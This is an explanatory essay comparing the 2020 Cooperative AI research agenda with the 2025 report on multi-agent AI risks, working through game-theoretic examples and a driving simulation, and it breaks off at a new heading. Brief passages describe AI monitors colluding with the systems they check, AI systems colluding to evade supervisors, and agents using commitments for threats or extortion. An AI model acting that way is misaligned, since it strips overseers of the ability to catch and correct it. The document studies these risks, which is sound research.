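# The 2025 report on multi-agent AI risks compared with the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda

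## The two documents and the game theory they share

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that studies how AI systems, and the people and organisations that use them, can reach outcomes that are better for all of them. Two documents set out its problems. In the 2020 agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues asked other researchers to build the capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In the 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues sorted the ways groups of AI agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In this literature, an agent is an AI system that acts with some autonomy, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

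How far have researchers built what *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) proposes, and does it prevent the failures that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes?

### Who wrote them, and for what purpose

Eight people wrote the 2020 agenda. The first author, Allan Dafoe, was then at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The other seven worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and one of them, Kate Larson, also held a post at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The group began drafting in August 2019 and dated the final version 15 December 2020. The main text runs to 33 pages, followed by a one-page appendix and the references.

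Dafoe and his co-author Thore Graepel presented the agenda on 12 December at a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, according to the programme by Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020), *Workshop*. The agenda was meant to recruit researchers. Game theory, research on human-machine interaction and several social sciences already included work on cooperation, but the people doing it seldom talked to each other. Dafoe and colleagues described their proposed field as a bet that such conversations would be productive.

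Money followed within months. In May 2021 four of the eight authors, with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, published a commentary in the journal *Nature*. As the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) summarises their case, cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, so somebody had to work on it directly. The same commentary announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with an initial commitment of $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research. Dafoe's own institute, in GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, credits the agenda with bringing the foundation about. (The Cooperative AI Foundation now names its funder as Macroscopic Ventures. This is the same body under a later name, according to the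 EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*.)

The foundation became a legal entity on 30 June 2021. Its charitable objects, set out in the Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, include research on "cooperative intelligence", defined as methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation with other AI systems or with humans. They also include protecting the public by promoting the safe use, development and regulation of AI. A report on risks therefore fits the charity's formal purposes as much as research on capabilities does.

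The 2025 report came out on 19 February as the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report. It grew out of talks in 2023 with the British government's AI Safety Task Force, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and some of its case studies came from a hackathon that year. The main text is 48 pages long. In its announcement, *New Report*, the foundation offered it as a base for researchers and policymakers to build on.

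The 2025 report lists 44 authors in five groups, ordered by size of contribution: the lead author, Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director; six organisers; twelve major contributors; twelve minor contributors; and thirteen advisors. Three of the eight authors from 2020 are among them. Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, both still at DeepMind, were major contributors and led the section on conflict with Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Larson was an advisor on the sections about conflict and private information. Dafoe is not an author, but Hammond and colleagues thank him for helpful discussions, and he sits on the foundation's board of trustees.

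The link between the documents is mainly institutional, since Hammond led and edited the whole 2025 report and the 2020 authors worked on particular parts. A difference between the two texts is therefore weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. The 2025 report also includes a disclaimer that being on the author list does not mean endorsing every claim, and that the contents do not necessarily reflect the views of the foundation, its trustees or its funders.

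### What counted as an AI agent

In 2020 the best-known AI agents played games. They had learned chess, Go, poker or the video game StarCraft II by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to score higher. Each worked inside one closed set of rules.

By February 2025 the typical agent was a language model with access to software tools, and these agents were just entering general use. Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as "still relatively rare", but cited some that traded financial assets and others that recommended actions to military commanders. OpenAI released Codex, its agent for programming and office work, two months later.

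Agents are now widely used. In September 2026 OpenAI reported more than 35 million weekly users for Codex and a sister product, ChatGPT Work, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Those agents work for one person, though, and neither figure measures how often agents with different owners interact.

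### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Both documents rely on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A game in this sense has players, a set of options for each player, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two delivery companies can each cooperate by sending the other live traffic data, or defect by withholding it. Sending the data lowers the sender's payoff by 0.5, because it helps a rival, and raises the receiver's by 1.5. Each company gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Dafoe and colleagues use the same payoffs, without the traffic story.

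If one company sends its data, the other gets 1.5 by holding back and 1 by sending. If the first company holds back, the other gets 0 by holding back and −0.5 by sending. Holding back is better by 0.5 in either case, so a company that considers only its own payoff will hold back. Both companies face the same payoffs, so both hold back and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had sent their data.

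Two concepts describe what went wrong. The first is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a company's payoff drops from 0 to −0.5 if it alone starts sending data. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either company can raise its payoff from 1 to 1.5 by withholding data.

The second is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Mutual defection lies off the frontier, since both companies prefer mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes lie on it, including the two in which one company exploits the other, because any change that helps the victim makes the defector worse off. The frontier therefore measures waste, not fairness. This matters for the 2025 report, which defines "conflict" as any outcome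 off the frontier among agents whose interests partly diverge. Taken literally, that definition includes mutual defection but excludes one-sided exploitation.

Some games have several equilibria, so knowing the equilibria does not always tell a player what to do. If everybody drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right, and if everybody drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. Either convention is fine, but drivers who follow different ones will collide.

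### Common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both companies prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but if only one holds back, each wants it to be the other.

A small change to the payoffs produces the other two types. If the companies merge, each of the two dispatch offices cares about the merged firm's total, so its payoff becomes the sum of the two original payoffs. If the companies stay separate and care only about being ahead of each other, each company's payoff becomes its own original payoff minus its rival's.

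| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Each receives the sum | Each receives the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The merged firm is a case of common interest, in which all players rank the outcomes the same way. The dilemma disappears because sending data adds 1 to the total whatever the other office does. Hammond and colleagues warn against confusing common interest with symmetry. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have similar goals, but they rank the outcomes in opposite order, unlike teammates who win or lose together.

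The rivals who care only about their lead are in pure conflict. The payoffs in every row add up to zero, so one rival can gain only if the other loses. Every outcome therefore lies on the Pareto frontier, and cooperation cannot make both rivals better off.

Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the simplest games, those with two players who have two options each. There are 144 distinct games if one looks only at how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by working together against the third. The classification counts possible games, not how often they occur in real life. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is also rare in the real world, though they did not measure this, and the 2025 report expresses the same impression.

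AI research had nonetheless concentrated on pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues checked this by sorting papers with keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counting citations. When machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited multi-agent research, around 10–15% of the citations were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. The gap is large, though the authors say the keywords were a rough proxy.

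The preference had a good technical reason. In a two-player game of pure conflict, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff no matter what the opponent does, and for games of moderate size a computer can find such a strategy efficiently. A designer can therefore build a strong player without knowing anything about its opponent. This guarantee disappears once interests overlap. The best action then depends on what the others will do, and two individually competent agents may have settled on incompatible solutions. Success at Go or poker is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cooperate.

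Repeating the game can make cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose the two delivery companies face the same choice every day, and after each day they meet again with probability *p*. One company plays "tit-for-tat": it cooperates on the first day and then copies whatever the other did the day before. Against this strategy, steady cooperation earns 1 per day, for an expected total of 1/(1 − *p*). Permanent defection earns 1.5 on the first day and nothing after that. Cooperation is at least as good if 1/(1 − *p*) ≥ 1.5, that is, if *p* is at least one third. Defecting for a single day and then returning to cooperation beats steady cooperation only below the same threshold. So when *p* is at least one third, both companies playing tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, and they cooperate every day. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, so repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation.

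### Vertical and horizontal coordination

So far each company has been a single player. Once a company hands the decision to an AI agent, there are two relationships to consider, which Dafoe and colleagues call "vertical" and "horizontal" coordination. Vertical coordination is between a principal and its own AI, such as a person and the assistant that answers their email. The principal's preferences take priority, so the assistant is supposed to do what the person wants. Horizontal coordination is between two or more principals, all of whose preferences count, and their agents may do the negotiating.

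The vertical problem, better known as alignment, is how to get an AI system to act on the values and preferences of its principal. Both documents leave it to other research, for somewhat different reasons. The 2020 agenda takes agents' preferences as given and asks what follows from them. It notes that successful alignment would give person and machine a pure common interest, which is only an edge case in the study of cooperation. Alignment research also pays relatively little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment. The 2025 report does not count a risk as multi-agent if it could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, however serious the risk may be.

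The delivery companies show that solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. If each company has an agent that pursues its owner's payoff perfectly, the numbers in the table stay the same, so both agents hold back the data and both owners get 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore establishes that alignment is not sufficient for good outcomes. The 2025 report relies on earlier theoretical work to make a stronger claim, that capable and aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes.

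Cooperation between agents is also not enough without alignment. Two agents that pursue something other than what their owners want may cooperate very well with each other and leave both owners with nothing.

Alignment and cooperation problems overlap in practice. When a single AI system acts for several people who disagree, aligning it means settling a dispute among them. Many proposals for keeping one AI system aligned use a second AI system to check its work, but this check fails if the two systems collude.

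## How the capability list of 2020 maps onto the risk list of 2025

Dafoe and colleagues devote about half of their 33 pages to the four capabilities. Before that, they describe more briefly the situations in which agents can cooperate, and they end with three pages on possible harms. Hammond and colleagues devote ten pages to miscoordination, conflict and collusion, then 23 pages to seven "risk factors", the mechanisms that can cause these failures. They then discuss AI safety, governance and ethics in five pages. For nearly every failure and risk factor, they give a definition, examples of how it can arise, one or more case studies, and directions for research.

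### Four capabilities and four games

Dafoe and colleagues introduce the capabilities through a series of two-player games. Each new capability addresses a problem the earlier ones leave unsolved.

The 2020 capability list starts with understanding, an agent's ability to take into account the consequences of its actions, how others will behave, and what those others believe and want. The example is a "one-sided assurance game" in which two researchers each choose to work on problem C or problem D. The second researcher prefers C whatever the first one does. The first is happy with either problem, as long as both work on the same one. She gets 1 if they match, −0.1 if she works on C alone and 0 if she works on D alone.

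Suppose she thinks her colleague will choose C with probability *q*. Choosing C is then worth *q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) to her, and choosing D is worth 1 − *q*. C is better only if *q* is at least 11/21, or about 52%. If she knows nothing about her colleague's tastes, she may pick D and end up working alone, which is worse for both of them. The problem disappears once she learns what her colleague prefers.

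In the Stag Hunt, both players know all the payoffs and can still fail to cooperate. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while each can hunt hare alone. Hunting stag together gives each of them 1, hunting hare gives 0, and hunting stag alone gives −1.2. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hunter who thinks the other has a 50% chance of choosing stag expects −0.1 from stag and 0 from hare, so hare is the safer choice. Communication solves this because if one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the other's best reply is also stag, which gives the first hunter a reason to keep to the announcement.

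Talking helps less when the players want different equilibria. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Both get 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Either driver can announce a plan to drive straight, but the other can pretend not to hear or refuse to believe it. Commitment helps here, because a driver who commits to a course of action makes backing out impossible or ensures that it leaves them worse off. Once one driver has visibly committed to driving straight, the other swerves, since swerving yields 0.5 and driving straight yields 0. This prevents the crash, though it gives the larger payoff to whoever commits first, and two drivers who commit at the same moment still collide.

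A commitment can secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it is conditional. Suppose one delivery company binds itself to send its traffic data if and only if the other does. The other company then gets a payoff of 1 by sending its data or 0 by withholding it, so it sends. If the first company instead bound itself to send its data no matter what, the other would do better by withholding its own.

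The two companies may be unable to make such a promise binding by themselves, and may need a court, a shared platform or a reputation worth protecting. Dafoe and colleagues class all of these as institutions, a broad term for the conventions, norms and formal rules that structure behaviour. One way to change the Prisoner's Dilemma is to make the companies meet repeatedly, so that tit-for-tat becomes an equilibrium. Another is to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 0.5 for withholding data would make sending it the better choice whatever the other company does. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that changing the game in this way is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

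This order reflects a theory. Some political scientists argue that rational agents fail to cooperate either because they lack information or because they cannot bind themselves to a deal. Understanding and communication address the lack of information, commitment addresses the inability to make binding deals, and institutions support all three capabilities. The sequence is not strict, though. A receiver can't interpret a message without already sharing some background knowledge with the sender, and Dafoe and colleagues note that solving an information problem can sometimes remove the need to solve a commitment problem.

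More understanding also does not always lead to more cooperation. Suppose two players know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. Both will defect in the tenth round, because no later round can reward them for cooperating. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning only works if each player knows that the other knows the number of rounds, knows that the other knows this, and so on for about ten levels. Players who know less about each other's knowledge may keep cooperating for some time.

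### Who cooperates, and from whose point of view

The 2020 agenda also divides the field by who is trying to cooperate: people, machines, organisations such as firms and states, or a mixture. This matters because a skill that works among machines may fail with people. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that did well with other autonomous cars but struggled with human drivers who asserted themselves, sometimes just by inching forward at an intersection. The field also includes cooperation among people in which AI is only a tool, such as software that translates between two negotiators.

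Another division is between the individual's view and the planner's view. From the individual's view, the task is to help one agent reach its own goals where cooperation is beneficial. For example, a self-driving car that needs to cross several busy lanes has to convince another driver that it will pass through that driver's lane and not stay in it. The planner is responsible for a whole population and wants to make it better off. A planner might work out the best congestion charge for a city, or design a navigation app whose routes leave every driver better off than if they had all chosen for themselves.

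Understanding, communication and commitment mostly belong to the individual's view, and institutions to the planner's. The two views overlap in practice, because a planner needs to know what individuals want, and an individual who can think about the whole group may spot changes that would benefit everyone.

### Two questions and three failures

Hammond and colleagues base their classification on whether we want a group of agents to cooperate or compete, and whether the agents' goals are identical, partly different or completely opposed. This gives six combinations.

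| | Identical goals | Partly different goals | Completely opposed goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| We want cooperation | Miscoordination | Conflict | Empty: no joint gain is possible |
| We want competition | Collusion | Collusion | Empty: nothing to collude over |

Two cars have miscoordinated if both want to let an ambulance through but pull over to opposite sides and block it. Fishing fleets that empty a lake they all depend on are in conflict, even without violence. Sellers that keep prices high when they should be competing are colluding.

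The right-hand column contains games of pure conflict. Hammond and colleagues exclude the upper cell because cooperation cannot benefit both sides in these games. The lower cell is also empty, at least for two agents, because any secret deal that helped one would hurt the other.

Agents with identical goals can collude, although the word usually describes rivals who stop competing. If an AI system and the one that checks it share a goal that their developers never intended, the checker may let the other system's bad behaviour pass. This counts as collusion because the two cooperate when their developers wanted them to act as opponents.

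The line between identical and partly different goals is not sharp. Two autonomous cars on the same road have different passengers and destinations, and each might gain a few seconds by overtaking. Hammond and colleagues treat the cars' goals as approximately identical because a collision would harm both far more than overtaking could benefit either. A crash therefore counts as miscoordination, although under a strict reading of the definitions it would be conflict.

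Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want.

*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, makes a similar division. It treats miscoordination as a "proper failure", meaning that agents miss their own objectives, and holds that shared technical standards can reduce it. It attributes conflict and collusion directly to the agents' incentives, and claims that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift towards harmful behaviour if it benefits them, whatever their safety training. The games from 2020 support only the narrower conclusion that agents that respond to payoffs will defect while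 defection has the higher payoff, and a fine or a binding agreement can change the payoffs. The account also leaves out conflicts caused by missing information, in which two parties fail to agree on a deal that both would prefer because neither knows what the other would accept.

Other researchers have used the three categories. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of a simulated society of AI agents, classifies crime among its agents as conflict in this sense.

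### The seven risk factors

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion are names for outcomes. The risk factors are ways of getting there, and most of them can operate whatever the agents' goals are. Hammond and colleagues list seven:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, and may have reasons to hide them.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, changes how the whole group behaves.
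- Selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices favour agents with harmful traits or skills.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another produce feedback loops and unpredictable behaviour.
- Commitment and trust: agents miss joint gains because nobody believes their promises, or they use binding commitments to make threats.
- Emergent agency: a group of agents has goals or abilities that none of its members has alone.
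- Multi-agent security: interactions among many agents create new methods of attack and new targets.

One factor can lead to different failures. A lack of information about each other may cause agents with the same goal to miscoordinate and agents with different goals to end up in conflict. Several factors can also contribute to a single dispute, which may start because one side lacks information, escalate as each side reacts to the other, and continue because neither trusts the other to stop. Hammond and colleagues say that their list may be incomplete and that its categories overlap.

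The evidence for the factors was uneven. Emergent agency is the only one without a case study. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its announcement that most of the dynamics in the report had not yet emerged.

### Where each capability went

Almost everything on the 2020 list has a counterpart in the 2025 report, but often in a different role. The table gives the closest match for each topic. "Example" means a way a failure or risk factor can arise.

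| Topic in the 2020 agenda | Closest match in the 2025 report | Role in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: others' behaviour and beliefs | Modelling other agents | Research direction for miscoordination |
| Understanding: private information | Information asymmetries | Risk factor |
| Understanding: learning preferences | Pluralistic alignment, in which one AI system serves several people | Topic in the part on ethics |
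| Communication: shared background knowledge | Communication | Research direction for miscoordination |
| Communication: limited capacity and delays | Limited interactions; communication constraints | Examples under miscoordination and information asymmetries |
| Communication: honesty when interests differ | Deception; truthful AI | Example and research direction under information asymmetries |
| Communication: teaching | No section | None |
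| Commitment | Commitment and trust | Risk factor |
| Institutions: conventions and norms | Norms and conventions | Research direction for miscoordination |
| Institutions: central rules and incentives | Incentives among agents; agent governance | Research directions for conflict |
| Institutions: reputation systems | Institutions and normative infrastructure | Research direction under commitment and trust |
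| Possible harms: collusion | Collusion | One of the three failures |
| Possible harms: coercion | Coercion and extortion; threats and extortion | Examples under conflict and under commitment and trust |

The 2025 report's research directions for miscoordination are modelling other agents, communication, and norms and conventions, which correspond to three of the four capabilities from 2020. The fourth, commitment, is missing because the agents in these cases have exactly the same goal and so have no reason to break a promise to each other.

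Commitment also changed its role more than any other capability. In the games in the 2020 agenda, it is mainly something that agents lack and need. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues call it "dual-use" and give its dangers as much room as its benefits. This is mostly a shift in emphasis, since Dafoe and colleagues had already pointed out in 2020 that the skills that make a promise believable can also make a threat believable.

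Unlike the 2020 agenda, the 2025 report has no chapter on institutions, though it covers most of the same topics. It discusses norms under miscoordination, incentive schemes under conflict, reputation systems under commitment and trust, and liability and regulation in the part on governance. It does not treat the design of institutions as one problem, let alone as the harder and more important one.

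### What the 2025 report dropped or reduced

Of the topics in the 2020 agenda, cooperation among people loses the most coverage in the 2025 report. The report has no section on machine translation, which Dafoe and colleagues saw as a way to increase trade and productivity because people could deal with each other without learning a new language.

The 2025 report also leaves out teaching, which had a subsection in 2020 covering machines learning from people, people learning from machines, and machines teaching each other. Dafoe and colleagues argued that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi, would be much more useful if people could learn directly from its inner workings. They also explained that teaching is hard to train by reinforcement learning because the reward comes only after the student has learned, long after the actions that earned it. The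 nearest thing in the 2025 report is a proposal to train agents on a curriculum of increasingly difficult cooperation problems.

Both documents include a planner, but the group being planned for shifts from people to AI agents. One of the 2020 agenda's two opening examples is COVID-19, where countries would have gained from sharing data, pooling supplies and investing together in vaccines. Dafoe and colleagues also discuss how AI could help design voting systems, and mention Polis, an online platform that takes into account opinions people write in ordinary language. In the 2025 report, the planner is usually a designer who sets incentives for AI agents or a regulator who restricts them. People appear mainly as principals, overseers and possible victims of manipulation.

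The 2025 report retains some of the 2020 agenda's interest in using AI to help people cooperate. Hammond and colleagues note that AI could help settle human conflicts by finding solutions that people have missed, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator, but they warn that people may adopt it to gain an advantage over their rivals. In the section on governance, they briefly suggest that governments could support new platforms for collecting citizens' views.

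The 2025 report also has no counterpart to the main optimistic claim of 2020. Dafoe and colleagues proposed the hypothesis that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off overall. They gave three reasons:

- Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so any harm must come from its effects on others.
- Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, much as the balance between two chess players stays the same if both improve. Gains in cooperative skill add up.
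- Larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, have historically done better than smaller parasitic or rival ones.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a price-fixing cartel also benefits its members by definition, and its customers may lose more than the members gain. Dafoe and colleagues accepted that the argument depends on the social context, and called this an important open question. The third reason shows that large structures tend to win, but it doesn't show that the people in them are better off.

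### What it added

The 2020 agenda has no section on network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency or multi-agent security. All five involve factors that a game between two fixed players leaves out, such as who is connected to whom, how agents change over time, and who might attack them from outside.

The analysis of the Stag Hunt assumes that the hunters will settle on one of the two equilibria, so the only problem is which one. But agents that keep learning from each other may never settle. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Under modest conditions it leads a single agent to the best strategy, but several agents using it together can end up in cycles. Knowing the equilibria then does little to help a designer predict how the agents will behave.

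Dafoe and colleagues had already touched on these topics in 2020. They compared the planner's view of a large population to statistical physics, which studies how the behaviour of a whole emerges from many interacting parts. They also discussed cryptography and secure hardware, but mainly as ways to help agents share information and keep promises, whereas the 2025 report discusses security mostly in terms of attacks.

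The two documents also treat competition between agents differently. Dafoe and colleagues suggested that strong competition between groups might be a good way to teach agents to cooperate, although it might be hard to do this without also teaching them to coerce. Hammond and colleagues warn that competitive training could favour aggression, deception and vengefulness. Both can be right, because they describe different kinds of competition. Competing against another team gives teammates a reason to help each other, but an agent whose score depends on doing better than every other agent has a reason to harm the others.

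The 2025 report discusses cooperative dispositions, an agent's tendency to cooperate as distinct from its ability, much more than the 2020 agenda does. An agent may understand its partners, communicate well and keep its commitments, and still choose not to help. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which simple learning agents cooperated more when they gave more weight to future rewards, or when their designers gave them an aversion to unequal outcomes. They caution that nobody can count on adjusting the goals of every agent, since different companies build the agents.

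The 2025 report is also more concrete, with 13 case studies, three of which are original experiments. It discusses military uses of AI separately under conflict. The governance section covers questions such as who should pay when several agents together cause harm, and the ethics section covers small harms that add up. For example, a person may lose little privacy to any one AI system but a lot to twenty of them, and several slightly unfair systems may all disadvantage the same people.

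### How far the authors' own description holds

Hammond and colleagues write that, unlike earlier work on cooperative AI, including the 2020 agenda, they discuss collusion and focus more on the mechanisms of failure than on the capabilities needed to address them. They also add perspectives from complex systems and security, and draw out implications for governance and ethics. In describing the report's scope, they admit that they "almost entirely" neglect the benefits of systems with many agents, such as more evenly distributed gains from AI and help with cooperation.

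The 2025 report says little about benefits, as it acknowledges. The exceptions are scattered remarks, such as one on mediation, and a footnote suggesting that sufficiently robust AI systems could make fewer errors of judgement than people in a military crisis.

Dafoe and colleagues already warned in the 2020 agenda, in a subsection called "Exclusion and Collusion", that pricing algorithms might collude without communicating. But that subsection is only two paragraphs long, whereas the 2025 report gives collusion about three pages and makes it one of the three main failures. The 2025 report also covers a case that the subsection does not mention, in which AI systems collude to get around the people or programs that supervise them.

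Mechanisms are harder to separate from capabilities. Each game in the 2020 agenda already describes a mechanism of failure: a researcher misjudges a colleague's preferences, two hunters have no way to coordinate, a driver ignores an inconvenient message, a company cannot make a binding promise. In the 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues still call for many capabilities, and they propose pursuing cooperative dispositions "alongside the cooperative capabilities described above".

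About 16 of the 2025 report's 40 research directions would build a capability in the 2020 agenda's sense. These are all three directions for miscoordination, five of the six for conflict, all four for information asymmetries, three of the five for commitment and trust, and one of the five for selection pressures. The count is approximate because some directions could be classed either way. Secure protocols for communication between agents, for example, defend against attacks, but agents could also use them to make commitments.

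The distribution depends less on such choices. Where the 2025 report covers the same ground as the 2020 agenda, most of its research directions would build capabilities, but none of its directions for collusion, network effects, destabilising dynamics or emergent agency would do so. For these problems, Hammond and colleagues mostly propose better theory, monitoring, simulation, testing and regulation. Their proposals on collusion aim to make cooperation between agents harder.

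## Failures among agents that share a goal

Agents that want the same outcome can still miscoordinate when there are several good ways to act and each works only if everyone picks the same one. Hammond and colleagues measure miscoordination by how far a group falls short of the best result it could achieve. They expect it mostly where one person or company assigns several agents to the same task, for instance because parts of the work must happen in different places at once, or because one agent should be able to take over if another breaks down.

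### How confident a hunter has to be

In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag yields 1 with a partner and −1.2 alone, while hunting hare always yields 0. If one hunter thinks the other will choose stag with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected value of *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), or 2.2*p* − 1.2. This is better than hunting hare only if *p* is above 6/11, or about 0.55.

The other hunter makes the same calculation, so each needs to be fairly confident that the other is fairly confident. A little doubt on either side is enough to make both hunt hare.

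The hunters' interests are not quite identical, because a failed solo hunt hurts only the one who tried it. Adding up the payoffs, as with the merged delivery firm, makes them identical. Each hunter then gets 2 if both hunt stag, −1.2 if they hunt different animals, and 0 if both hunt hare. If *p* is the probability that the other hunter chooses stag, choosing stag is worth 2*p* − 1.2(1 − *p*) and choosing hare is worth −1.2*p*, so stag is better if *p* is above 3/11, or about 27%. Fully sharing the goal therefore halves how confident a hunter must be that the other will choose stag. But two hunters who both expect hare will still hunt hare, because switching alone would lower the total from 0 to −1.2.

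Once one hunter announces "stag" and the other believes it, stag is the best choice for both. The first hunter has no reason to lie, since she would get 0 from hare whether or not the other believed her. Hammond and colleagues extend the idea to any group with identical preferences, where one agent says what it will do and the others adapt.

This only works if somebody notices that there is something to announce, the message arrives in time, and both sides understand it the same way.

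### What researchers asked for and what language models supplied

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues saw understanding messages as a serious obstacle and called for research on "common ground", the background knowledge that both sides of a conversation take for granted. Building common ground takes effort at the start but saves effort later. For example, scuba divers learn only a handful of hand signs, each with one precise meaning, which is enough underwater. American Sign Language takes far longer to learn but can express almost anything.

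In 2020, machines mostly communicated in fixed codes designed for one purpose, such as online commerce. Researchers in "emergent communication" were trying to move beyond these codes by letting agents invent their own signals while they learned a task together. The agents managed this for tasks as complex as negotiation, even over channels that carried little information. But their codes usually lacked basic features of human language, such as combining known parts to build new meanings, and Dafoe and colleagues thought much work remained before such agents could talk to people.

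The 2020 agenda also called for agents that can model others, down to what one agent believes about another's beliefs. People can follow at least seven levels of such reasoning. Two games served as test beds. In Hanabi, a card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few hints. In Overcooked, a video game, players prepare meals in a shared kitchen and easily get in each other's way.

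Language models gave agents a common language, although no one designed the models for cooperation. They learn from human text, so agents from different companies can read each other's messages, and people can read them too. Hammond and colleagues also cite work suggesting that these models have some ability to reason about what others think, and note that agents built on the same underlying model may find each other easier to predict. Four of the 2020 authors had argued in *Nature* that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other research, but a common language did emerge that way.

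Agents need more common ground than a shared language. Two agents with different tools may both understand "the latest version of the contract" but open different files. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents have to connect words to the same things in their surroundings and know when to coordinate and on what.

### Partners who have never met

When agents cannot communicate fast enough, or at all, they face zero-shot coordination, the problem of acting well with a partner they have never met.

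Suppose two couriers must meet at a warehouse with one main gate and five identical side gates. Meeting at a side gate is worth 1, because it is closer to the goods, and meeting at the main gate is worth 0.8. Two agents that train together may settle on the third side gate, while another pair may settle on the fifth, and both pairs score 1 every time. If the pairs then swap partners, the new partners go to different gates and score 0. When training leaves each agent with a random favourite among the side gates, two strangers meet one time in five and score 0.2 on average. They would score 0.8 if both went to the main gate, the only one that stands out.

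Agents can therefore score well in training by relying on a habit that is useless with any other partner. Dafoe and colleagues say this sensitivity to a partner's particular strategy sets machines apart from people. Their list of ways to build common ground includes methods that exploit symmetries, such as the one between the side gates.

Hammond and colleagues tested the same problem in a simulation where an emergency vehicle comes up behind two cars on a two-lane road. A separate version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 controlled each car. The experimenters trained one further on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A third model, which can process images, described each scene in words, and the two driving models then each chose a simple action, such as moving to the right lane. A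 run counted as a failure if the two choices blocked the ambulance.

The American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 runs, or 77.5%. Two GPT-3.5 models without the extra training failed in only 2 of 40.

The gap is far too large to be chance, and clashing conventions are the obvious cause. A pair of models that had both learned American rules would have made a better comparison, because the extra training might have made the models worse drivers in other ways. The experiment also doesn't measure how common such failures are, since the experimenters chose two rules that contradict each other and gave the cars no way to communicate. On real roads, cars in the same place nearly always follow the same law. Hammond and colleagues warn that the set-up leaves out complex sensors and continuous steering. The models were already old when the results appeared in February 2025 and have long been superseded.

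Dafoe and colleagues also used self-driving cars as the first extended example in the 2020 agenda, to illustrate what a good driver needs. A car should know the local conventions, including which side of the road to drive on. It should understand a police officer's wave, warn the cars behind it about debris, and communicate well enough with another brand's software to drive close together in a convoy. The 2025 experiment removes two of these capabilities, knowledge of the other driver's convention and a way to ask about it, and the drivers' habits conflict. This confirms that the capabilities matter. The experiment does not test the harder question of whether a car that had them would clear the road in time when a decision takes a fraction of a second.

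### Working out who caused the result

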